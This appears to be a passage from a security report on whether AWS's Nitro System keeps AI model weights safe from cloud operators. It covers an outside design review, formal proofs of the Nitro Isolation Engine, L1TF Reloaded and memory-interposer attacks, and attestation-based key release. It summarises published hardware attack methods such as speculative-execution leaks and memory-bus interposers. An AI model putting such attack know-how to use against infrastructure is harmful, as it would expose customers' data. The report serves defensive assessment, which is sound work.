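A closer comparison is *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that NCC Group carried out for Google. Google's system runs AI models on private data from people's phones, using Google's own AI chips, and one of its main goals is to stop a rogue administrator from reading that data. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, 21 of them on the architecture and most of the rest on detailed reviews of components, including some source code. They reported 11 findings and rated none higher than medium.

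The consultants' test of how Google handles crashes is particularly relevant to Nitro. When a program crashes, a computer often saves a copy of its memory for engineers to examine, which would be a serious leak in a system like this. Google had turned that feature off. The consultants did not have permission to check this themselves, so Google deliberately crashed three programs while the consultants watched over a shared screen. No memory copy appeared. But the tool engineers use to investigate crashes did show the programs' error messages, which would expose any private data they contained. Google later replied that it removes such data automatically.

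An interview about memory copies might not have covered error messages. Nitro hosts also send logs and performance figures to AWS's management services, and Redford and Kuan do not discuss what those logs contain.

Anderson and colleagues recommended testing Google's system while it runs, to confirm that the technical controls do what the design requires. They also acknowledged that Google as a whole could still expose users' data, a point the Nitro review does not make as directly about Amazon.

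NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space, a Google service for running sensitive programs in isolation, describes a 2025 assessment that consisted mainly of tests in a production environment. A comparable test of Nitro's operator controls would require access that ordinary customers do not have, but AWS could presumably provide it, perhaps on hosts set aside for the purpose.

### What the review adds to AWS's word

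Before 2023, the case for no operator access rested almost entirely on AWS's own account. The review added the judgment of outside specialists who had read the API documentation and questioned the lead engineer. If AWS's documents had described an emergency login or a command for reading memory, the consultants would very likely have found it. To lie about the design, AWS would have had to give them false or incomplete documents, and several senior engineers would have had to go along with it. That is possible, but it seems unlikely for a company whose business depends on customers' trust.

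An honest mistake is more plausible, and the review offers much less protection against one. If AWS's engineers wrongly believed that a component blocked a certain kind of access, they would have passed that belief on to the consultants.

Design reviews can still find serious problems. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a review by another security firm, Trail of Bits, of a system for handling WhatsApp users' AI requests privately, lists 28 issues after 12 weeks of work, eight of them rated high severity. One of the eight was that the servers' signed proof of what software they were running never expired. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its proof indefinitely to pass off a fake server as genuine, as Trail of Bits explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). A careful reader could in principle have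 spotted that flaw in a description of the system, without running any code. NCC Group read Nitro's design documents and found no gaps, which is therefore some evidence that the design is sound.

The significance of NCC Group's clean result is hard to judge, partly because the Nitro report doesn't say how many person-days the review took. *Public Report* (Visinescu, 2024) describes a ten-day design review for Google that covered the protection of a single encryption key, whereas Redford and Kuan had to consider seven claims about an entire server platform. Their report also lists no findings or recommendations, unlike NCC Group's reports on Caliptra and Private AI Compute. Perhaps there was nothing to criticize, but AWS wrote the claims and commissioned the work, which makes a clean result less impressive than one from an open-ended search.

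NCC Group's review modestly strengthens the case that Nitro's design gives a remote operator no way to reach model weights on a rented server. It also offers slight assurance against theft by an engineer who writes Nitro software. It does not help settle whether a technician or Amazon itself could take the weights.

### Outside scrutiny since 2023

There seems to be no later public review of the operator-access claims, and NCC Group's is the only outside review mentioned in Wilson's 2026 slides. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) covers a related feature, isolated compartments that a customer can create within an instance. But it is guidance for developers, and its threat model covers attacks from the customer's own instance, not from AWS.

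AWS also undergoes general security audits. According to AWS's *2025 PiTuKri ISAE 3000 Type II attestation report available with 183 services*, an independent audit firm assessed AWS against 52 criteria from Finland's cybersecurity agency and found its controls suitably designed and operating effectively. The finding on operating effectiveness goes beyond NCC Group's review because it concerns how AWS works in practice. But the criteria apply to cloud services in general, and an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without examining the code that prevents operators from accessing a customer's memory.

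## Mathematical proof: the Nitro Isolation Engine

NCC Group left the hypervisor's code out of its 2023 review. AWS has since applied mathematical proof to a crucial part of that code, the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program beneath the hypervisor that controls access to customers' memory. Mathematical proof can rule out errors that interviews and ordinary testing would miss. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor. The proof is very strong evidence about the engine, but Project Rainier's Trainium2 machines have Intel processors and do not run the engine.

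### From testing to proof

A test runs a program on one input and checks the result. A program that manages memory can run under far more combinations of inputs and circumstances than anyone could try, so even thorough testing leaves most of them unchecked. Formal verification covers them all by reasoning about the program, much as a short proof can show that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. Engineers write precise descriptions of the program (the model) and of what it should do (the specification), then prove that the model always meets the specification.

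Such proofs are long and tedious, so a computer has to check them. AWS used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people build a proof interactively and the software fills in some of the steps. According to Amazon's article *Isabelle/HOL*, proof assistants typically allow only a limited part of their code to declare a statement a theorem. An engineer's mistake or a bug elsewhere in the tool might make a proof fail, but it should not cause a false statement to be accepted.

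AWS completed smaller proofs before it took on the engine. Wilson (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk, names two pieces of code that were verified earlier, the early start-up firmware and the part of the Nitro Controller that receives API messages. Cook and colleagues verified the start-up code with model checking, in which a tool automatically explores a program's possible behaviors. Model checking is good at showing that a program never makes a certain kind of error, such as writing outside its own memory, but proving that the program always does the right thing usually takes a proof assistant and much more human work.

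### The tables that map a guest's memory

When a guest uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a stage-two translation table, which lists the real location in the server's memory chips for every address the guest may use. A guest cannot read a location missing from its table, because none of its addresses lead there. Whoever controls the tables therefore controls which memory each guest can read.

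Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to programming-language researchers, that the engine controls these tables on Graviton5 servers. The engine separates guests from each other and from the hypervisor. To start a guest or give it more memory, the hypervisor has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall, and the engine decides whether to change the tables. The engine also controls access to devices and to the processor's registers, which hold the values a guest is currently working on.

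This matters for model weights because the ordinary Nitro hypervisor controls guests' memory, even though it has no login. On a Graviton5 server, hostile code in the main hypervisor would still have to get past the engine to reach that memory. An engineer who wanted to steal weights that way would need to change the engine, which is smaller than the main hypervisor and easier for colleagues to check.

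AWS designed the engine for verification from the start. It wrote the engine in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors, and used only a subset of the language that it could describe mathematically in Isabelle. Several processor cores can call the engine at once, so it needs locks to keep them from interfering with each other. The team proved those locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus.

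### What AWS proved

The most basic result is functional correctness, meaning that each verified hypercall does what its specification requires. The specification gives the conditions that must hold before the call and the results that must hold afterwards. A call to add a block of memory to a guest, for example, might require that no other guest is already using the block.

The same proof shows that the code always finishes and never stops with a runtime error. It also shows that the code is memory-safe, as the earlier proof did for the start-up code.

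A program can follow its specification and still leak data if the specification allows it, so AWS also proved confidentiality. Suppose a host runs two guests, A, which holds a model's weights, and B, which belongs to an attacker. Now suppose there are two copies of this host, identical except that A's private memory contains the real weights in one and random numbers in the other. At the start, B can observe no difference between the copies.

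Now the engine carries out the same operation in both. The theorem guarantees that B still cannot tell them apart. If *s* and *t* are the states of the two copies, and *s* ≈ *t* means that they look the same to the observer, then:

*s* ≈ *t* implies step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

Since this holds for each step, it also holds for any sequence of steps, whatever steps B chooses. If a bug made the engine give B a block of memory that A had just stopped using, without first erasing it, B would find pieces of the weights in one copy and random numbers in the other, so the proof would fail.

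The real theorem needs exceptions, because a guest that could release no information would be useless. A may send a file over the network, or reveal a little information in a request to the host. AWS lists the kinds of information that may leave a guest, and the theorem rules out everything else. If that list were too broad, the theorem would still be true but would offer little protection.

The result also depends on who the observer is. If it were only the other guest, the theorem would not cover an operator who had taken over the main hypervisor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving, call their definition of the observer "expansive". It most likely includes the hypervisor, since AWS built the engine partly to separate guests from the hypervisor.

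AWS also proved integrity, which means an operation on B leaves A's private state unchanged. Integrity helps prevent theft because an attacker who could write to A's memory might plant a program there that sent the weights out.

### Size and coverage of the proof

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Chong and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026. People wrote them with the help of Isabelle's automation. Amazon reports that an ordinary laptop could check the quarter-million-line version in half an hour.

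The number of lines reflects the work involved more than the security achieved. Much of the total describes the processor, the code and the properties to prove. Comparing the engine with seL4 is more useful. seL4 is a small operating-system core whose developers proved it correct in Isabelle, at first with a proof of about the same length. According to Amazon, seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of its code. That record is a good reason to take the engine's proof seriously.

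The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan wrote in 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but Chong and colleagues later described narrower coverage. They list as verified the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, the hypercalls for controlling a guest's power, various utility calls, and some of the code for handling aborts. An abort occurs when a guest attempts something that the processor cannot complete, such as using an address that is missing from its table. They still planned to verify the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to guests.

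AWS tests the engine's code for PCI devices like the rest of the engine, but has not announced a proof for it. This matters for AI servers because accelerators connect to the host through PCIe, and PCIe devices can often read and write the host's memory without the main processor handling each piece of data. If the code let a device access the wrong memory, it could expose a guest even if the guest's translation table were correct.

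### Assumptions behind the theorem

The proof holds only if several things outside it are true:

- **The compiler is correct.** AWS proved properties of the engine's Rust code, but the processor runs the compiler's translation of it. A compiler bug could introduce an error that is not in the Rust code.
- **The hardware is correct.** The proof relies on a specification of how Graviton5 behaves, and researchers have repeatedly found processors that leak data in ways their specifications do not describe.
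- **The model of Rust is accurate.** If Isabelle's version of the language differs from the real one, the theorem is about a slightly different program.
- **The specification is right.** People had to decide what counts as private, who counts as an observer and what a guest may release.

Saidi says the proofs assume that the compiler and the hardware work correctly, and Mulligan adds that the results depend on accurate modeling. AWS used Isabelle to generate runnable code from some of its specifications so it could test whether those specifications matched the real system. This testing reduces the risk of an inaccurate model but cannot rule it out.

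The theorem does not cover the Nitro Cards' firmware or a technician who taps the server's wiring. It also does not cover the memory on an AI accelerator, which the main processor's stage-two tables do not describe.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that AWS installs the verified program. It covers one version of the source code, and AWS builds, signs and distributes whatever runs on its hosts. Saidi says that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features. If AWS reruns them before every release, a leak that an engineer hid in a verified part of the engine should make the proof fail. To avoid that, the engineer would also have to weaken the specification, and reviewers would have a fair chance of noticing the change. But Amazon as a company could sign a different engine that had no proof.

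AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. This is generous, since the proof covers most of the central functions of one component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and leaves out the rest of the hypervisor. That omission is less serious because the rest has to go through the engine to reach a guest's memory.

### Whether outsiders can check it

When the engine launched in June 2026, AWS said it planned to make the source code and proofs available to third parties for independent inspection. That could mean publishing them or giving access only to a few reviewers AWS chooses, as it did with NCC Group.

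Some of the work is already open. AWS has released AutoCorrode, the Isabelle library it built for reasoning about Rust programs, and Wilson lists a 2026 white paper on the engine as open for public review. At PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, tutorial organizers explained the structure of the proof and gave participants an hour on the Rust part and an hour on the confidentiality part, with exercises from the project. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is a co-author of the 2026 conference talk. His involvement is good evidence that the team used Isabelle competently, but he cannot independently review work he co-authored.

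Publishing the files would be more useful than another set of interviews. An outsider could run the checker without trusting AWS's account of the result. It would be harder to read the specifications and judge whether the observer, the permitted releases and the model of Graviton5 are reasonable. The outsider would also need a way to confirm that a particular host was running a program built from those files.

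### Which servers run the engine

The first instances with the engine were the general-purpose M9g and M9gd. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* describes the engine as part of the sixth-generation Nitro System. Wilson calls it a default capability of Graviton5 processors, so customers do not have to switch it on. Dotson (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that AWS added more Graviton5 instances on December 1, 2026, including one that uses the new seventh generation of Nitro.

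A Trainium server also needs an ordinary processor to run the operating system and feed data to the AI chips. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists Intel Xeon Sapphire Rapids processors and fifth-generation Nitro for Trn2 instances, which have Trainium2 chips. It lists the same for Trn2u, the version for UltraServers, in which several servers work as one machine. The engine's proof relies on a description of Graviton5, so AWS could not simply apply it to an Intel machine.

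AWS does not offer Trn2 as bare metal, so a customer cannot avoid the hypervisor that way. The protection of Claude's weights on these hosts depends on the ordinary Nitro hypervisor, which has no published proof of this kind. Trn2 does not support hibernation, which removes one possible way to copy an instance's memory.

The position is less clear for Trn3, the newer instances with Trainium3 chips, because AWS sells two versions. In their hardware analysis *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) expected the 64-chip version to use x86 processors, the family that includes Intel's. The figures in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* are consistent with this. They work out to 192 virtual processors and 2,048 GiB of host memory per server, the same as in the largest Intel-based Trn2 instance.

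For the 144-chip version, Patel and colleagues reported one Graviton4 processor for every four Trainium3 chips and said AWS could move to the next generation of Graviton later. AWS now advertises "Graviton as host CPU" for Trainium without saying which generation. Its product page, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*, mentions neither the host processor nor the engine. AWS may have upgraded to Graviton5, but it would probably have advertised mathematically proven isolation, since that would be an obvious selling point.

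| Server | Host processor | Does it run the engine? |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton5 instances, such as M9g | Graviton5 | Yes |
| Trn2, including UltraServers | Intel Xeon Sapphire Rapids | No |
| Trn3 with 64 chips | Probably x86 | Almost certainly not |
| Trn3 with 144 chips | Graviton4 at launch | Not at launch, and no sign of it since |

There is therefore no public evidence that the proof covers any Trainium machine. That could change with Trainium4. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS expects Trainium4 UltraServers to start entering production in the second half of 2027. A Graviton5 host would protect the weights while they were in the main processor's memory, on their way to the AI chips. The proof would have to cover PCI devices before it established much about the connection to the chips, and it would still not cover the chips' own memory.

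The older proofs may be more relevant to Rainier today because they cover the start-up code and the Nitro Controller's message handling, neither of which depends on Graviton5. But they don't show that the hypervisor on a Trainium host keeps a guest's memory private.

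## Attack experiments: processor flaws and physical access to memory

AWS's proof assumes that the processor works as specified. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly used processor flaws to read data from other programs sharing the same chip. Others have opened a server and attached a device to its memory. A team based in Amsterdam tried to exploit processor flaws on live Nitro hosts, with a fairly good result for AWS. Nobody seems to have published an attempt at a physical memory attack on any Nitro machine.

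### How L1TF Reloaded works

To save time, a modern processor runs instructions before determining whether the program needs them or has permission to run them. It discards the results if the instructions should not have run, but the discarded work leaves data in the cache, a small, fast memory inside each processor core. An attacker's program can often infer that data by timing its own memory accesses.

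L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) is a flaw that researchers discovered in Intel processors in January 2018. It lets a guest read whatever is in its core's cache, including data that belongs to the hypervisor or another guest. Newer processors do not have the flaw. On older ones, a complete fix in software would make virtual machines much slower, so cloud providers instead clear the cache before a guest resumes and keep guests that don't trust each other from using the same core at the same time.

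These measures leave a gap because each core can run two tasks at once, and the hypervisor sometimes runs alongside a guest on the same core. Linux developers knew about the gap but doubted that anyone could exploit it in practice.

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a guest to read the server's memory on a processor with the L1TF flaw. They found a routine in KVM, the open-source hypervisor on which AWS and Google both based their own, that a guest can call with a number of its choice. The routine checks that the number is within bounds, but a processor working ahead may fetch data from far outside those bounds before the check finishes. Such code is common and harmless by itself, because the guest cannot read the fetched data. On a processor with L1TF, though, the guest can read it from the cache. By choosing the number, the guest also chooses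 which part of the server's memory is fetched.

The researchers called the combined attack L1TF Reloaded. They tested it on AWS C5 and Google N1 instances with both companies' permission, using ordinary customer accounts and no inside information. They rented whole hosts so that no other customer's data was at risk, and both companies confirmed that these hosts run the same hardware and software as shared ones.

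### What leaked from Google and from AWS

On Google's hosts, the attacking instance stole the private key of a web server running in another instance. Anyone with that key could impersonate the website. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average. Finding a starting point in the server's memory took most of that time, ranging from half an hour to three days. The attack also succeeded in all ten runs in which the team added instances that kept the memory, disks and network busy, as other customers might.

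The first stages of the attack also worked on AWS. The attacker could read the hypervisor's memory at about one byte per second with roughly 95% accuracy. At Google, the accuracy was only about 50% because of an extra defense that Google has not described publicly. The attacker on AWS also discovered that two other instances were running on the host, but could not read any of their data.

The reason is that AWS removes customers' memory from the Nitro hypervisor's address space, a design choice it had already described in its white paper. An ordinary Linux hypervisor keeps the server's entire physical memory in its address space, so an attacker who tricks it can make it fetch anything in that memory. The Nitro hypervisor could be tricked in the same way as Google's, but the data the attacker wanted was not in its address space.

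This is probably the best outside evidence of how real Nitro hosts behave. NCC Group assessed only the design, whereas Hertogh and colleagues confirmed on a production machine that the hypervisor's main memory map leaves out guests' memory. They also found that the hypervisor does not store guests' register values in the usual place. They did not check whether guest data might leak from other places, such as the buffers that hold data moving to or from a device.

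Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that they first looked for the hypervisor's records about a victim instance in the main map and did not find them. They later found the records in another part of the hypervisor's address space and leaked them from there. The records did not include the instance's contents, but the leak showed that removing something from the main map does not always make it unreachable. The team encouraged Amazon to publish the details of the defense "as their security hinges on such details".

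### How AWS responded

In Saidi's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, AWS told customers that guest data on Nitro "is not at risk" from the attack and that they did not need to do anything. This claim is slightly stronger than the experimental result, since the researchers found no way to reach guest data but did not search everywhere. AWS may have good grounds for it because it knows exactly which memory it removes, but it did not give the researchers those details.

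Both companies installed the team's patch for the faulty routine. Google also paid more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud program had given, and added a defense that keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach most of the time. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025), Amazon called the research "impressive" and said it had sponsored part of it. The sponsorship is a reason for some caution, but the published paper openly describes what AWS leaked.

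The leak still mattered because an attacker who can read the hypervisor's memory learns where everything is, which makes other bugs easier to exploit. The researchers said the attack weakened AWS's security without putting customer data at direct risk.

They also ran versions of the attack for months, and AWS and Google both said their monitoring never detected it. The log of administrative commands would not have revealed the attack, because it uses none of those commands.

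### Why a dedicated cluster lowers the risk

Nobody could copy a frontier model directly this way, because a single terabyte would take more than 30,000 years at one byte per second. A sensible attacker would instead steal something short, such as a password or an encryption key (the web server's key was 256 bytes), and use it to download the weights through an ordinary connection.

The attacker also needs an instance on the same host as the victim. An AWS employee could rent an instance like anyone else, but getting it onto the right host is much harder when one customer uses the whole machine. If Anthropic's instances fill their hosts on Rainier, as the description of a cluster built for Anthropic suggests, those hosts have no room for an attacker's instance. Dedicated and shared hosts differ only in how AWS assigns instances to them, so the protection depends on those assignments. An insider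 who could change them might be able to place an instance beside the victim's on a dedicated host with spare capacity.

L1TF Reloaded would also fail on Rainier's Trainium2 servers because their Sapphire Rapids processors are too new to have the L1TF flaw. The processors may still have other flaws. Hertogh and colleagues list similar flaws that researchers reported in Intel processors in 2019 and 2023 and in AMD processors in 2025.

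The ordinary servers that manage training jobs and store credentials may be a weaker point than the cluster itself, because some could be on shared hosts with older processors. By the team's count, four of AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose instance types may run on processors with the L1TF flaw.

More recent work shows that attacks between cloud customers are still improving. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs for many customers. The attack stole a login token from another customer's program at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times faster than earlier attacks on that service. Cloudflare found no sign that criminals had used the weakness. The result is only weak evidence about Nitro, because Cloudflare runs several customers' programs inside a single process, which isolates them much less than separate virtual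 machines would.

### Which AWS servers encrypt their memory

A technician at the rack could read a server's memory without exploiting a flaw in the processor. In most servers, the main memory is on removable modules connected to the processor by exposed wiring, which the technician could tap. The technician could also chill the modules, pull them out and read them elsewhere, since cold memory keeps its contents for a short time without power.

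Processor makers responded by encrypting everything that leaves the processor for main memory. Intel's version is Total Memory Encryption, and AMD's is Secure Memory Encryption. *YAVIN* (2026) explains that both put the encryption hardware in the processor's memory controller, so the memory modules and wiring carry only encrypted data.

AWS now says memory encryption is always on for instances with Graviton2 or later processors, or with third-generation or newer Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC processors. Trainium2 servers have fourth-generation Xeons, so their main memory is presumably encrypted too. The older Intel servers in the L1TF experiment do not have this feature.

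Memory encryption helps against a thief who removes a module or taps the wiring, but not against hostile software on the host, because the processor decrypts data for any program with permission to read it. A hostile hypervisor would have access to the decrypted data. Protection against a remote operator therefore depends on Nitro's software and its lack of a login.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

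In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that could get around this kind of encryption with cheap equipment. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

| Attack | Systems tested | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Readable data from protected programs on Intel, and a way to defeat AMD's attestation |
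| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | The key a server uses to sign its attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and other secret keys |

The attacks targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), processor features that combine memory encryption with extra barriers so that even a server's owner should not be able to read what a customer runs on it. Researchers at Georgia Tech describe TEEs on their *TEE.fail* page as a way to reduce the trust that customers must place in remote servers. AWS does not rely on TEEs to keep its operators out, but the attacks still matter to AWS because they exploit a weakness in the underlying memory encryption.

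That encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail, which observe memory traffic without changing it. The interposer records encrypted data on its way to memory, and the attacker learns which encrypted values correspond to which readable ones. If a program keeps writing one of a few predictable values while it uses a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal the key. The TEE.fail team used stolen attestation keys to run programs on an Nvidia AI chip outside its protected mode while still passing the check meant to detect this.

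Battering RAM targets memory instead, using an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same place in a memory module. This lets an attacker capture encrypted data and later make the processor decrypt it. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works, says the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel and AMD's existing fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same team, check for duplicate addresses when a server starts. The new interposer gets past these checks by creating the duplicates after startup.

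### The chipmakers' replies

Intel did not offer a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), its security notice about the attack, Intel repeated its position that its products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. According to SecurityWeek, AMD also published an advisory and took essentially the same position.

A proper repair would require new hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older version of Intel's technology for consumer computers resisted this class of attack because its encryption changed every time the processor wrote to memory. Server owners cannot add this protection with a software update.

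It is unclear whether AWS or any other cloud provider has replied publicly to the three attacks. A provider would probably point to its guards and locked doors, and *TEE Anchor* also describes well-guarded cloud data centers as more resistant. But those measures offer little protection against a technician whom the provider has let in.

### What the attacks would mean on a Nitro host

TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three attacks to Rainier. Intel's notice lists fourth-generation Xeons, the generation used in Trainium2 servers, among the affected processors. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on the previous generation of memory, which those servers don't use.

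Some of Nitro's protections would still hinder an interposer attack. In the TEE experiments, the attacker controlled the server's software as well as its hardware, because a TEE is supposed to withstand both. Controlling the software makes it much easier to put the victim's data where the interposer can reach it and to pause a program at a useful moment. A technician at a Nitro host would have access to the hardware but no login. The technician would also have to turn the server off to fit the interposer, which would clear its memory, and then wait for AWS to put it back into service with the right customer on it. Replacing faulty memory is routine in a data center, though, so fitting the interposer might not attract much attention.

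Nitro's startup checks would probably not detect an interposer, because they verify firmware and an interposer can be attached to the memory wiring without changing any firmware. Wilson says the Nitro Security Chip protects against physical attacks, but nothing AWS has published describes a defense against tapping the memory.

Even a technician who listened successfully might not get the weights. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, and one block can hold eight 16-bit weights. The researchers matched encrypted blocks with readable ones when the data was predictable, but eight weights have far too many possible combinations for that. The technician would have a better chance of recovering a key from a program inside the instance. If the developer had used that key to encrypt stored copies of the weights, the technician would still have to obtain one of those copies. During use, most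 of a large model's weights are in the memory inside the Trainium package, which has no socket where an interposer could fit.

The experiments show that memory encryption gives weaker protection against a skilled technician, but not that the technician could copy Claude. They probably matter most for AWS's confidence that encryption can make up for a lapse in building security. The equipment for tapping encrypted memory now costs less than many laptops, although using it still takes considerable skill. Before 2025, a customer could reasonably have assumed that such an attack required a well-funded laboratory.

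### Newer attacks without an interposer

Two attacks reported in 2026 bypass AMD's protections with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the extraction of a root secret from AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors. The processor derives its attestation keys from that secret, so an attacker who has it could make a compromised server look genuine. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported an attack that changes how an AMD memory controller arranges addresses, then reads and writes protected memory, including that of the processor's security firmware.

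Neither attack applies to the Intel processors in Trainium2 servers, but both show how the hardware assumption in AWS's proof could fail. In the attack that InfoQ describes, the security checks happen before the memory controller rearranges the addresses, so a check can approve one location while the controller accesses another. A proof that software sets up its memory tables correctly would not detect that kind of fault unless its hardware model included it.

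### Reading successes, failures and gaps

L1TF Reloaded proved that one customer could steal another's key from a Google host in 2025, and no design documentation could have outweighed that evidence. But the result applies only to particular processors and software, and Google has since changed the software. The result also does not show how many similar flaws remain.

The failed attack on AWS is more informative than most, because an outsider usually cannot tell whether a system resisted an attack or the attackers made a mistake. Here the same team succeeded with the same method on Google and on its own server, and on AWS it read the hypervisor's memory but could not get past the barrier that AWS had described. This is good evidence that the barrier exists and works against this method, though a different attack might expose guest data that AWS has left accessible to the hypervisor.

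The lack of published physical attacks on Nitro is much less informative. The teams behind the interposers could buy Intel and AMD servers to test, but AWS does not sell Trainium chips or Nitro Cards, and its standard EC2 terms deny customers physical access to the hosts. No published experiment seems to have physically tested a Trainium chip either. Amazon may well have run such tests itself, but it has not published any results.

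An outside laboratory would therefore need AWS's help to find out whether a technician could tap a Trainium server. AWS has helped outside researchers before, giving the Amsterdam team permission, free computing time and help from its security staff. Lending a hardware laboratory a Trainium2 server with dummy weights would be a larger favor, but it would not put customer data at risk.

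## Attestation: what a customer can check for itself

A customer can run an attestation check every time an instance starts, whereas a laboratory would need Amazon's help to tap a Trainium server. The instance presents a signed statement of the software it started with, and a key service releases the key to the weights only if the customer has approved that software. On AWS, this is a good check on the customer's own software but a poor check on Amazon, because Amazon's system signs the statement.

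### Releasing a key to one machine image

Suppose a developer has saved a checkpoint, meaning a copy of a model's weights, and wants only one particular set of software to be able to open it. AWS engineer Alex Graf and a colleague demonstrated a way to do this at Amazon's re:Invent conference, using the four-gigabyte weights of a small open model, according to an automatic transcript by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With some details from AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the procedure is as follows:

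1. The developer builds a machine image, the file from which an instance starts. It contains an operating system and the program that runs the model, but no tools for logging in. The build software also computes hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in the image changes.
2. KMS, AWS's key service, generates a data key, and the developer encrypts the checkpoint with it. The developer then stores the encrypted checkpoint with a copy of the data key that only KMS can decrypt.
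3. The developer adds a condition to the policy in KMS. KMS may decrypt the data key only for an instance whose hashes match those from step 1.
4. The developer launches an instance from the image. While it starts, NitroTPM records hashes of the software that loads. NitroTPM is a virtual security module that the Nitro System attaches to the instance.
5. A program in the instance creates a public key and a matching private key, then requests an attestation document from NitroTPM. The document contains the recorded hashes and the public key, and the Nitro hypervisor signs it.
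6. The instance sends KMS the document and the encrypted data key. KMS checks the signature and compares the hashes with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key and immediately encrypts it again with the instance's public key.
7. The instance recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

An ordinary instance would fail at step 6 even if an administrator with a valid password had launched it. Someone who intercepted the reply from KMS could not decrypt it, because the private key stays in the instance. Attestation also improves on the way AWS handles an encrypted storage volume, where KMS encrypts the data key for whichever host another AWS service specifies. With attestation, KMS uses the public key in the signed document, so an insider would have to forge a document to redirect the data key.

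AWS lets customers monitor these requests in their logs, so a developer can count how often KMS has released the key. The policy also needs protection, because anyone with permission to edit it could presumably add the hashes of a second image that does allow logins.

A customer who does not want to rely on KMS can keep the keys with an outside service, but must then write the code that checks attestation documents, which is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* is for these customers. The outside service should send the instance a random number to include in its document, so that nobody can reuse an old document. Trail of Bits advises users of a related AWS feature to check the document's timestamp as well.

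### What the hashes cover

NitroTPM keeps its measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with the hash of the next component:

new value = hash(old value, hash of next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. If a malicious program loads early, it changes the value. To change it back, the program would have to find an input that produces the right hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with modern hash functions.

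The registers mainly record the first stages of start-up, so they would miss parts of an ordinary machine image. AWS therefore has customers build an Attestable AMI (Amazon Machine Image), which has a single boot file containing the core of the operating system and the command line that configures it. The command line includes a hash of the whole file system, so the boot file's hash also covers the file system. If someone changed one line of the model-serving program, the file system would no longer match its hash, and correcting that hash to hide the change would alter the boot file's hash.

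The table draws on AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, which describes the registers.

| Part of the machine | What the signed document shows |
|---|---|
| The customer's boot file, and through it the operating system and programs | A hash, in PCR4 |
| The command line passed to the boot file | A hash, in PCR12 |
| The customer's rules on which boot files may run | A hash, in PCR7 |
| AWS's own initial boot code | A constant value, in PCR0 and PCR1 |
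| The hypervisor and the Nitro Cards | Only that a Nitro hypervisor signed the document |

With PCR7, the developer can sign each new image and have KMS accept any image with that signature, which avoids editing the policy after every update. But an old image with a known security flaw still has a valid signature. To block it, the developer has to issue a new certificate and update the policy. For something as valuable as a frontier model, the exact hash in PCR4 seems worth the extra policy updates.

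A matching hash shows that the software is the same as before, but not that it is safe. AWS advises customers who want to lock out their own staff to remove all interactive access, include only trusted software, put a firewall inside the instance, make storage read-only, and accept only authenticated and logged API calls. This closely resembles what AWS says it did to its own hosts. Customers could build such an instance before September 2025, but AWS (2025) acknowledged in its launch announcement that they could not verify that a given instance was configured this way. Attestation adds the most protection against rogue employees of the model developer, because the no-operator-access claim does not cover them.

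The measurements also cover only the instance's start-up. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a lasting change to an instance will make it fail attestation after its next restart. Until then, an intruder who exploited a bug in the running program would leave the start-up hashes unchanged. Attestation alone also would not stop an attack like Rocha and Correia's, which moved the customer's machine after the check had succeeded, so customers still depend on AWS's ban on such moves.

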